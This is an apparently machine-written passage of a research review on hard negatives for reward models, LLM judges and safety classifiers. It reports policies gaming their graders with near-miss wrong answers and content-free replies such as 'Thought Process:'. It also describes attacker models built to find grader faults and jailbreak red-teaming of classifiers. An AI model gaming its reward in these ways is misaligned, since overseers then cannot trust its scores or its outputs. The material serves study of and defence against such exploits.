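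The wrong answers that the judges accepted looked like ordinary schoolwork. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge gave this answer a score of 0.82 out of 1. An LLM and Wang read 220 accepted answers that the automatic marking had counted as wrong. They found a mistaken plan of calculation in 127, an arithmetic error in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. The accepted wrong answers were usually shorter than the rejected ones, so the policies did not win acceptance by padding. Finishing the answer also made little difference. The smallest judge accepted 97% of the wrong answers that were cut off at the length limit and nearly all of the complete ones, so training it on truncated negatives alone would not have fixed it.

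Twelve cells on one set of school problems are a narrow basis for general conclusions. The policies were small, no judge had more than 8 billion parameters, and the judges gave their verdicts without writing out any reasoning first. The cells are not independent, because they share judges and policies. Wang also chose some of the measures after seeing part of the results.

Both Wang and Lyu and colleagues trained without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that many developers now omit this penalty because it slows learning, and propose penalizing large policy gradients instead. In one of their experiments, a small Qwen policy exploited a judge that had the right answer, and the policy's true performance collapsed. With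 the gradient penalty, its performance kept improving. Their theory covers only exploits where the grader's score rises to a sharp peak, so a policy could still settle in a broad region of wrong answers that the grader scores highly.

Wang's fluent solutions are near misses, whereas the responses in Lyu and colleagues' experiments have no content at all. At the start of training, about 76% of the 0.5B policy's samples were wrong, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge passed 26.5% of the wrong ones. That makes about 13 accepted wrong answers in each step of 64 samples, or 52 in a step of 256. The natural exposure of the content-free responses was below 0.03 in a step of 256. The policies and judges differ, so only the orders of magnitude can be compared, but near misses seem to earn rewards from the first step, while content-free responses earn them only after the policy happens to find one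 that works. The policy can then give that same response to every prompt without solving anything.

These results suggest that a grader needs both near misses and content-free answers as negatives. Near misses train it to check an answer's content, but the accurate verifier compared real answers well and still passed empty ones. Content-free negatives would teach it to require an answer, but not how to add 5, 8 and 28. This inference is untested because none of these studies compared graders trained on each kind alone with one trained on both.

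Developers could easily overlook content-free negatives such as a stray symbol. A stray symbol was among the hardest negatives for several of these judges, as measured by the margin under the current grader. But developers who select hard negatives by their quality or their resemblance to good responses would discard it, because it ranks about lowest on both.

### Why benchmark accuracy does not settle robustness

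In Wang's experiment, judges that were better at separating the starting policy's right answers from its wrong ones accepted fewer wrong answers late in training. Over the 12 cells, the rank correlation between this ability and how much the policy fooled the judge was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The test of this ability contained the same sort of mistake that the policies later exploited, while the accuracy test for the fine-tuned verifier did not.

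Even when a test includes the right mistakes, an average score can hide how the grader handles them. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that score a robot's performance from camera images. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Some failures were near misses, where it opened the upper drawer instead, but in most of the others it achieved very little. Luo and colleagues trained the same policy on different rewards in a simulator, which recorded what the robot actually did.

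| Reward | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Simulator's own record of success | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Robometer, the main reward model in the study, looks reliable by the usual standard. It separated the starting policy's successes from its failures with a ROC-AUC of 0.850. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 0.539, little better than guessing. The overall figure is a weighted average:

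overall AUC = λ · AUC(success against wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) · AUC(success against other failures)

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. Here λ was only 17%, and Robometer separated successes from the other 83% of failures with an AUC of about 0.91. The easy negatives in the test concealed its inability to handle the difficult ones.

A developer who watched the success rate would have missed the problem too, because successes rose along with the failures. Luo and colleagues explain why both can rise. When training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With mild training, an outcome therefore becomes more common whenever its average reward exceeds the policy's overall average.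 Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, so the first two became more common and the feeble failures became rarer. Lyu and colleagues found the same condition for a judge that only accepts or rejects, where a fault must pass more often than the average response to become more common.

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so a developer can apply it before training. Luo and colleagues used it in nine studies, comparing the wrong-object failures with the attempts those failures could replace. The rule was right in all nine, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. In the most striking case, a stacking task, training on Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. The drawer result also held on a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials after training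 on Robometer and in 10% after training on the simulator's record.

Luo and colleagues recommend adding hard negatives in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object. Lee and colleagues had already trained RoboReward on videos relabelled with instructions the robot had not carried out, but it still gave wrong-drawer failures the same average score as successes, 0.95. This suggests that the hard negatives would have to be quite specific.

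*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in LLM judges that explain their verdicts. It compared Qwen3 14B, a general-purpose model, with the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model. Their scores differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks of preference pairs. Each judge then supplied the reward for training a Qwen3 8B policy. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy improved only when trained with Qwen3 14B. Its average performance collapsed when trained with the Reward Reasoning Model.

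The two judges differed in how often they reached a correct verdict for the wrong reasons, such as preferring a response for its bullet points when it was better for its content. Gemini 3 Pro identified these verdicts by comparing each judge's explanation with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, they made up 59% of the Reward Reasoning Model's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3 14B's. Across the graders that Lai and colleagues used to train policies, benchmark accuracy correlated with the policy's later performance at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. A stricter score, which counts a verdict only if its reasons are also right, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

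These correlations come from a few graders, most of them versions of the same two Qwen models. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations it used as the standard, so the strict score partly measures agreement with Gemini.

Lai and colleagues then trained judges by rewarding a correct verdict only if its reasons matched the reference, so a right verdict with a wrong reason became a negative example. The policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.7 over eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 when the judge had been rewarded for correct verdicts alone and 59.1 when the judge was untrained. The last two figures do not fit the explanation. Training on verdicts alone raised the share of the judge's correct verdicts that had wrong reasons from 40% to 47% on HelpSteer3, yet the policy did slightly better than with the untrained judge.

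## Can new negatives repair an exploited grader?

When a policy exploits a fault in a grader, a developer can label examples of the exploit as failures and retrain the grader. This usually fixes that fault. It is harder to tell whether the retrained grader also rejects exploits that nobody has listed. The best test is to train a new policy against it, but not every study does this.

### Twenty thousand first sentences

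Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) began the repair described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5 72B, had a reference answer for every question. By the end of the run, the policy answered 94% of questions with only the words "Thought Process:", and the judge passed about 90% of the policy's answers.

Zhao and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 answers that the same 72-billion-parameter model had labeled pass or fail. For 20,000 of the questions, they asked GPT-4o-mini for a step-by-step solution and kept only its first sentence. For the train question, that sentence might be "To find the arrival time, we add the journey time to the departure time." This is true but doesn't answer the question, so they labeled all 20,000 sentences as failures. They then fine-tuned two Qwen models on the 180,000 examples and called the results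 Master-RMs.

They tested the verifiers with ten content-free answers: a blank space, three punctuation marks, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in four languages. None of these appeared among the added negatives. The table gives the false acceptance rate over five datasets and the agreement with human verdicts on 500 ordinary answers.

| Verifier | Average false acceptance | Worst case | Agreement with people (kappa) |
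|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, the source of the labels | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| 7B, trained on the 160,000 answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| 7B, trained on all 180,000 examples | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
| 32B, trained on all 180,000 examples | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary answers. Training on those alone cut the 7B model's average pass rate for content-free answers from 12.6% to 1.1%, although the trained verifiers also had a different prompt, which may explain part of the drop. This verifier passed almost no content-free answers on four of the five datasets, but on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it passed a blank space 11.5% of the time. Adding the first sentences to the training data reduced that figure to 0.1%. The worst remaining case was a colon, which passed 2.9% of the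 time.

The 72B model was by far the easiest of these verifiers to fool, but the 7B model did not learn this weakness from the 72B model's labels, probably because the 160,000 answers included few content-free ones for the larger model to mislabel. Ordinary training doesn't always prevent this weakness. The fine-tuned verifier in *From Accuracy to Robustness* became worse at rejecting most kinds of content-free answer.

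The 32B verifier's errors were also concentrated in NaturalReasoning, where it passed the Spanish word for "Solution" 5.4% of the time. The 7B verifier trained without the extra first-sentence negatives passed it only 0.2% of the time. Among untrained Qwen judges, the 32B and 72B models accept more content-free answers than the 7B and 14B ones, so the 32B verifier may have started with a stronger tendency to accept them. Zhao and colleagues did not train a 32B verifier on the ordinary answers alone, so it is unclear how much the extra negatives helped.

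The repair generalized beyond its training examples, because adding English sentences also made the 7B verifier better at rejecting blank spaces and punctuation. It already rejected the foreign words without those sentences. It seems to have learned that a response must contain an answer. But none of the ten test responses contains one, and Zhao and colleagues chose them because they had fooled other judges. They also looked for new content-free responses that fool GPT-4o by searching for sentences similar to the known ones, and found that it accepted "Let's do this step by step." on half of the GSM8K problems. They don't report running such a search against a Master-RM or training a policy against one.

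The new negatives could also have made the verifier too strict, or biased it against GPT-4o-mini's style, since that model wrote every added sentence. The human comparison could not reveal this bias because a Qwen model wrote all the answers in it. The verifier shows no sign of general damage on VerifyBench, a benchmark with human labels, where its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5% but rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on the harder version.

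For mathematics, developers may not need to retrain the judge. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5 72B's average false acceptance rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. They suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare their own solution, instead of the response, with the reference. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, where judges often need the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

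### Two graders that disagree

First sentences are easy to collect once someone knows that content-free answers are a problem. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, developed a method called Adv-RM that searches for unknown faults. It works on open-ended tasks, where there is no reference answer, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train two reward models, for example on the same preference pairs in a different order. One is the target and the other serves as a check.
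2. Train a language model, the attacker, to write responses that the target scores highly and the check scores as low as possible.
3. Keep the responses that the target scores above the starting policy's average and on which the two graders disagree unusually strongly.
4. Make each one the rejected response in a new pair, with an above-average response from the starting policy as the chosen one.
5. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack that one in turn.

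As long as the target's score is above the starting policy's average for the prompt, the attacker's reward is

target score − λ · check score

Otherwise it receives a large penalty. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so the attacker gains far more from a low check score than from a high target score. With λ = 10, a response with a target score of 1 and a check score of −3 gets a reward of 31. A response that both graders rate highly, with a target score of 3 and a check score of 2, gets −17. The uneven weights matter because two graders can give the same good response different scores. When Bukharin and colleagues weighted both scores equally, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 16%.

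Nobody labels the new pairs, so the method treats disagreement as evidence that a response is bad. To test this, Bukharin and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of quality. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among the starting policy's ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among the attacker's responses (−0.70). Strong disagreement is therefore useful for finding negatives, but the small disagreements seen in ordinary training are weak evidence of which response is better.

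The attacker also succeeded against three published reward models. For each model, people judged 50 of the attacker's pairs and agreed that the model had scored the worse response higher in 79% to 100% of them. Each model had a different fault. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. One of Nvidia's models accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and another favored responses without punctuation. Attacks on one model seldom worked on another, so a developer cannot simply reuse negatives from someone else's grader.

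An LLM would have been a poor substitute for the human judges. They confirmed 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nvidia model, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24%.

Bukharin and colleagues then used their repaired reward models to train policies. With ordinary human preference data, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained on a conventional reward model. In the experiment with the 70-billion-parameter standard, the policy's peak quality rose only slightly. The repair therefore mainly delays when training starts to do harm. It hardly changed the grader's accuracy on RewardBench (83.3% before and 84.0% after).

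The same experiments compare Adv-RM with RRM, an earlier method that adds weak negatives, in pairs whose rejected responses come from other prompts. Bukharin and colleagues found RRM a strong baseline, but training was more stable with Adv-RM. RRM made the dataset two to five times as large, whereas Adv-RM added about 1,000 pairs, so the adversarial negatives seem to have helped more per pair. However, the two sets of added pairs differ in size and in their chosen responses. Bukharin and colleagues suggest using both methods.

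Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacker keeps generating nearly the same text, which causes the reward model to overfit.

After two rounds the attack no longer worked, but this means only that the attacker could not find more responses on which the two graders disagreed. If the preference data nearly always favor confident answers, both graders may give a high score to "The train arrives at 15:35, as the timetable confirms", and the search will miss it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that they can miss faults shared by all their graders, and two reward models that differ only in the order of their training data probably share many.

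The idea of training a grader against an attacker predates Adv-RM. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed searching for cases where a reward model and people disagree, and people have since searched by hand for such cases with a classifier that flags injuries in stories. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a verifier against provers, models that write solutions to convince it. Bukharin and colleagues point out that this works only where a rule can check the answers, as on GSM8K. Adv-RM can be seen as a successor for open-ended tasks. It replaces the rule with a second grader, which makes its labels less reliable. The model that Di and colleagues trained to write plausible wrong solutions fills only the prover's role.

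### A reward model that guides the search

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, search for failures without a second grader. They first train a language model on preference pairs with the labels flipped, so that it tends to write responses that people would reject. While it writes, the reward model under attack steers it towards a high score. At each step, the language model proposes its most likely next tokens, and the method chooses the one with the highest value of

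r(x, response so far + token) + α · log π⁻(token)

Here r is the reward model's score, π⁻ is the probability under the flipped model, and α controls how strongly the method favors fluent text. The flipped model produces bad responses, and the steering pushes it towards ones that score well. Pathmanathan and Huang also do the reverse, steering a normally trained model towards low scores to find good responses that the reward model underrates, which they use as the chosen responses in new pairs.

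They do this for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that such pairs have the most influence on a reward model. The original pairs have wide margins and so hardly any gradient weight. Pathmanathan and Huang keep only the new versions that the reward model ranks incorrectly, which have negative margins and so gradient weights above 0.5. They add these pairs to the original data and retrain the reward model from scratch.

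The guided search was no better at finding bad responses with high scores than random edits or asking a language model for variations. It was better at finding good responses that the reward model underrated. The results therefore support generating new chosen responses more than they support this way of generating negatives.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the repaired reward models, both built on Mistral 7B, by having another language model alter the test responses in four ways. It padded them, repeated harmful phrases, misspelled harmful words or put those words in capitals. On average, these changes reduced the repaired models' accuracy less than the original models', although the repaired models did slightly worse with capitals. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell after the repair from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so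 the drops amount to three pairs and about nine, and could be due to chance.

Policies trained on the repaired reward models were about as good as before, or slightly less harmful according to Gemini. But Pathmanathan and Huang stopped the reinforcement learning early, so their results don't show how well the repaired models resist exploitation by a policy trained for longer. They don't claim the models are robust to every kind of rewording, since no search of this kind can generate all possible failures.

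### Updating the grader while the policy trains

A grader repaired before training must still score new kinds of responses that the policy learns to write during training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SAVE, which updates the reward model at every training step on responses the policy has just written. SAVE uses no new human labels or outside judge.

SAVE gives the reward model an extra output, called the anchor, that predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. Responses that score above the anchor count as positives, and those below it count as negatives. SAVE discards responses that score too close to the anchor, then trains the reward model to score the remaining positives further above it and the remaining negatives further below it.

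A simpler method would pair the highest-scoring response in each group with the lowest-scoring one. Wang and colleagues object that this trains the reward model to separate the two responses' scores even when both are correct. Suppose all of the policy's answers to the train question are right, with scores between 3.9 for "a quarter to four" and 4.1 for "15:45". The simpler method would treat "a quarter to four" as the rejected response. Because the margin is only 0.2, the pair has a gradient weight of 0.45, and the reward model learns to penalize a way of writing the time. If SAVE's anchor is at 4.0, both answers lie within 0.1 of it and SAVE can discard them.

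This protection does not last for the whole of training. SAVE keeps a response if σ(|score − anchor|) is at least μ, where

μ = (2 − p)/2 and p = min(1 − m₀ + t/T, 1)

Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and m₀ is a constant that sets the initial strictness. Once t/T reaches m₀, p equals 1 and μ equals 0.5. Every response passes that threshold, because σ of a nonnegative number is at least 0.5. From then on, SAVE can also push two correct answers apart if one scores slightly above the anchor and the other slightly below.

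Starting from a 3-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, Wang and colleagues measured the grader's average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Training of the grader | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 76.0 |
| More training on fixed preference pairs | 76.4 |
| Highest against lowest score | 76.1 |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.5 |
| SAVE | 77.3 |

The total gain is 1.3 points, of which 0.8 depends on the policy changing during training. With a smaller policy, the average reached only 76.7. Wang and colleagues also used the improved grader to train a new 4-billion-parameter policy, which had a length-corrected win rate of 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7% for a policy trained with the original grader.

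These results show that SAVE can improve a good grader, but not that it can repair an exploited one. SAVE takes its labels from the grader's own scores, so if the grader gives a colon a higher score than 15:45, SAVE treats the colon as a positive and raises its score further. Correcting a fault that the grader already rewards requires labels from another source, such as a person, a reference answer or another grader.

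*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method with the same problem. R2M uses the highest-against-lowest rule and adds a loss term that widens score differences within a group, which often become very small late in training. The added term could worsen the problem of two correct answers. R2M still raised length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.9 to 6.1 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. But its grader also takes the policy's internal representations as input, so the gain may have little to do with how R2M chooses negatives.

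### Penalties in place of negatives

In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, proposed leaving the reward model as it is and correcting its scores. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses together with their scores. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage and can add one written penalty to a list. A smaller LLM judge then checks every response against the list. The method, called Dynalize, calculates the reward as

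reward = reward model's score − 0.5 · (number of penalties that apply)

It removes a penalty from the list when none of the sampled responses trigger it any longer.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen policy for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to patients as a counselor and writing short stories. They measured quality with an outside benchmark for each task.

| Reward | Counseling, best score | Counseling, after 200 steps | Stories, best score | Stories, after 200 steps |
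|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the policy's reward kept rising while its benchmark scores fell. By the end, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and about 60% of its counseling replies began with "Okay". With penalties, the policy's benchmark scores peaked higher and fell less afterwards. In counseling, about half of its final advantage came from one of the benchmark's five categories, which covers communication problems typical of AI. Clinical accuracy improved much less, from 3.54 to 3.73. Dynalize therefore seems to have been most effective against verbal habits.

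Dynalize can act only after a habit has appeared. The habit of beginning replies with "Okay" spread just as it had without penalties until the list included a penalty for it. If the model that writes the penalties adds one too late, that penalty has little effect, because training compares each reply with its group's average. When a share q of the group has the habit, the penalty lowers the advantage of those replies by 0.5 · (1 − q) and raises that of the others by 0.5 · q. If 60% of the replies begin with "Okay", each of them loses 0.2 and every other reply gains 0.3. If all 16 replies in a group begin with "Okay", the penalty lowers all their rewards equally and has no effect.

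Baldo and colleagues also tried the repair that follows from the earlier methods, retraining the reward model on the habits that Dynalize had discovered. A policy trained on the new version still hacked the reward, and adding penalties to that version still improved the policy. This is evidence against relying on a single round of new negatives. It doesn't contradict Adv-RM's results, since Bukharin and colleagues delayed the decline but didn't rule it out.

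Penalties can also miss bad outputs. The language model has to recognize a habit as undesirable, and it may overlook a wrong sum in a fluent solution. The judge that applies the penalties is also a grader, so a policy might learn to hide a forbidden habit from it by changing the wording.

### What repeated rounds cost

Training Adv-RM's 8-billion-parameter reward model takes 32 hours on one A100 GPU, and training a policy takes 192, so ordinary RLHF takes 224 hours. Each adversarial round requires another attacker, which takes as long to train as a policy, and another reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672 hours. With three times the computing, the policy could train for two to three times as many steps before its performance declined, but its best result improved little.

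The search takes 192 of the 224 hours in each round. Master-RM avoids it because Zhao and colleagues already knew which fault to remove. They needed only 20,000 short texts and one pass of fine-tuning, but someone would have to notice a different kind of fault and build new negatives for it. Pathmanathan and Huang's search doesn't train an attacker by reinforcement learning, but the reward model has to score every candidate token. With ten candidates per step, a 200-token response takes 2,000 scorings.

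SAVE and R2M require extra computation throughout policy training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this for SAVE. R2M updates only the scoring layer and a small added module, because Huang and colleagues consider retraining the whole reward model at each step "computationally prohibitive". In Dynalize, the judge checks 512 responses at each of 200 steps, or 102,400 in all, while the larger model that writes the penalties runs at most 40 times.

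A developer who plans to train many policies can reuse a repaired grader for all of them, whereas Dynalize has to run its judge again for each policy. But a new policy may find faults that the repair missed. When Lyu and colleagues blocked a policy's first exploit, the policy soon found another. A developer should therefore plan for several rounds of attack and repair, and the last round should use an attacker that played no part in producing the negatives.

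## Which negatives do safety classifiers need?

A safety classifier's positive examples are harmful texts, so its difficult negatives are harmless texts that look harmful, whereas a reward model's difficult negatives are bad responses that look good. Letting harm through is therefore a false negative for a safety classifier, while passing a wrong answer is a false positive for a verifier. "Missed harm" and "false alarm" are clearer names for a safety classifier's errors.

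Suppose a developer wants to flag requests for help with burglary. "How can I open a stranger's front door without a key?" is a positive example. The train question is an easy negative, and "I've lost my key, so how would a locksmith open my front door?" is a difficult one. Suppose also that half of the burglary requests mention a front door, but only 0.5% of ordinary harmless questions do. If the training set has equal numbers of each, 99% of the texts that mention a front door are harmful. A classifier can then do well in training by detecting the topic rather than the harm, and it will flag the question about the lost key too.

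Suppose the developer then replaces half of the harmless examples with questions about front doors from tenants and locksmiths. Only about half of the texts that mention a front door are now harmful, so the classifier has to learn a different distinction, such as whose door it is.

The classifier's ideal score for a text x is again a log ratio, plus a term for the balance of the training set:

score = log [p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless)] + log (number of harmful examples / number of harmless examples)

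Doubling the number of ordinary harmless examples changes only the second term. It lowers every score by log 2, or 0.69. The developer could get the same effect by raising the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a text. Adding harmless questions about front doors changes the first term and lowers the scores of texts about front doors more than those of other texts, which changing the threshold cannot do.

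### What a false alarm costs

Lowering a safety classifier's threshold catches more harmful texts but causes more false alarms. If missing one harmful text is as bad as raising k false alarms, and the classifier's probabilities are accurate, it should flag a text whenever the probability of harm is above 1/(1 + k). For k = 500, that is about 0.002.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used thresholds this low in an early project. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier trained to detect sentences in which a character in a story is injured. The team used it to filter a story generator's output, with thresholds between 0.0017 and 0.0021. The classifier flagged about a quarter of harmless sentences, but this hardly mattered because the generator could write another one. People preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered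 ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

A chatbot can tolerate far fewer false alarms, because each one leaves a harmless question unanswered. Harmful requests are also rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests. With a false alarm rate of 25%, it blocks about 2,600 harmless requests for every harmful one it catches, compared with 40 at a rate of 0.38%.

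Ziegler and colleagues focused mostly on finding harmful text that their classifier missed. They paid contractors to write sentences that described injuries but that the classifier scored below 0.05, had GPT-3 paraphrase some of them, and then gave the contractors a tool that suggested word changes. These examples resemble the adversarial negatives used to repair reward models, except that harmful examples are positives for a safety classifier. About 18,900 of them replaced ordinary examples in a training set of 166,000.

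After adversarial training, the average time contractors needed to find another failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Earlier rounds of training also slowed the tool-assisted attack, so some of the benefit carried over between related attacks. But contractors could still find failures, and nobody tested the classifier against a very different kind of attack. On ordinary test data, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training. These misses were too rare to show whether the training had made ordinary use safer.

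The false alarm rate hardly changed either, although human labelers judged only about a third of the new examples to be injurious and the rest were mostly harmless texts close to the boundary. Reducing false alarms requires harmless texts with high scores, but the contractors had searched for texts with low scores.

### Harmless examples from a list of permitted topics

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a more deliberate way to choose the harmless examples. Anthropic developed the classifiers to stop its Claude models from giving out information about weapons. One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the response as the model writes it. Both train on texts that a language model writes from a "constitution", which consists of a list of restricted topics and a list of permitted ones. For chemical weapons, the restricted topics include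 buying and purifying controlled chemicals, while the permitted topics include common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The training data also contain a fixed pool of ordinary harmless requests and responses.

The first version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. About 183 active participants attacked this version for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a subject.

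A later version, trained only to detect chemical weapons, increased refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations by just 0.38 percentage points. Claude blocked over 95% of a held-out set of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers in place, compared with 14% without them. Sharma and colleagues expanded the permitted list for this version, but they also added training data, varied the texts in more ways and reset the thresholds, so the results can't be attributed to the list alone. The participants in the 3,000-hour test never attacked this version.

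Sharma and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment that left out all the harmless texts written from the permitted list but kept the ordinary pool. Robustness to jailbreaks was over 40% higher with these texts than without them. Leaving them out also reduced the total number of harmless examples, however, so part of the gain may come from having more data. Harmless examples can help a classifier catch harm because Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds to catch the most jailbreak attempts while keeping false alarms under fixed limits. A classifier that confuses household chemistry with weapons raises more false alarms, so it needs a higher threshold to stay under those limits and misses more harm.

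To find out which topics mattered, Sharma and colleagues divided the permitted list into three groups and retrained the classifiers without each of them:

- harmless chemistry
- harmless topics outside chemistry
- harmful topics outside chemistry

These classifiers are meant to detect only chemical weapons, so their permitted list includes other harmful topics, and a plan to rob a bank counts as a negative. Leaving out any group of negatives clearly made the classifiers worse, especially the one that classifies responses, and no single group was the most important for both. The burglary classifier would likewise need as negatives questions from locked-out tenants, questions about trains and requests for help with forging a train ticket.

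The choice of starting model can also cause false alarms. Classifiers built on a version of Claude already trained to avoid harm did worse than classifiers built on the plain pretrained model. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the earlier training conflicts with their narrower definition of harm, for example by teaching the model to treat every discussion of explosives as harmful.

Some negatives turned out to be too difficult. For the first version, Sharma and colleagues had a language model invent new attacks and found that adding them to the training data helped. They left this data out of the chemical-weapons version because its "benign" examples were too close to the restricted topics to label reliably. Near misses for reward models are also hard to label reliably.

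False alarms are rare on average, but their rate varies widely between users. On 1,000 chemistry questions from real conversations, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model had not refused, about nine times the increase in refusals on general traffic. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, which are much more advanced. Larger classifiers raised fewer false alarms on these questions at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry.

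Missing negatives may be another reason. In early trials, Sharma and colleagues reduced false alarms by adding permitted topics that the previous classifier had wrongly flagged. A developer could try the same with advanced chemistry, although an expert would have to check the labels.

### A harmless twin for each kind of harm

Astroware AI applied this idea more systematically in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), its report on an open classifier that reads users' requests. Astroware divided its harmful and harmless topics into 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, a language model wrote harmless counterparts with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary but a legitimate purpose. For example, a request for help with arson and its harmless counterpart may both contain the word "accelerant", but the counterpart comes from a fire investigator. The counterparts use nine kinds of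 legitimate purpose, including law, history, journalism and medicine.

Astroware includes separate negatives for false alarms on requests that resemble a particular harm, such as the fire investigator's, and for false alarms on everyday requests with, say, an aggressive tone or unusual formatting. Of the 1.26 million requests in the dataset, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harm, and 17% are other harmless requests.

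A twin that contains usable harmful instructions teaches the classifier to let such instructions through, and one that is too general doesn't help it separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A language model therefore checks the requests against the list and rewrites any that no longer match it. Astroware also keeps each twin and its harmful original together when it splits the data into training and test sets, because otherwise a classifier could recognize a test request from its twin's topic and vocabulary.

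In an early design, Astroware translated only the harmful requests into other languages, so the classifier learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Astroware solved this by translating the harmless counterparts as well. But when harmless translations reached 65.6% of the data, the classifier caught less of the harm in English benchmarks, so Astroware limited their number.

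The released data are still not fully balanced. Harmful requests make up 45% of the English examples but only 25% of those in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so the odds that a training request is harmful are about 2.4 times as high in English. The classifier may therefore have learned to treat the other three languages as a mild sign that a request is harmless.

Astroware tested two HaloGuard models, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks. Their average F1 scores, which combine the share of harm caught with the share of flags that are correct, were 90.9 and 92.1. The best of eight other open classifiers, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 87.0. The smaller HaloGuard model missed 9.5% of harmful requests and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The larger one missed 7.7% of harmful requests, but *HaloGuard 1.0* gives its false alarm rate as 4.7% in the results and 3.5% in the abstract.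 It is therefore unclear whether the larger model flagged more or fewer harmless requests than the smaller one.

The lead is also partly due to familiar test material, because many of the training requests imitate the style of prompts from the published training sets of four of the seven benchmarks. The larger model's two biggest leads, 8.9 and 7.3 points, were on two of these four. On the other three benchmarks, it led by 6.4 points on one, tied for first on another and came just behind the best classifier on the third. The classifiers have different base models and training data, so comparing them cannot show how much the twins contributed.

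Astroware also reviewed 1,420 of its classifier's errors, using its own list of topics as the standard. It concluded that most of the classifier's apparent misses were harmless texts mislabeled as harmful. Some of these may be labeling mistakes, but others may be disagreements about where harm begins, which is where difficult negatives lie.

### Reasoning that considers harm without doing it

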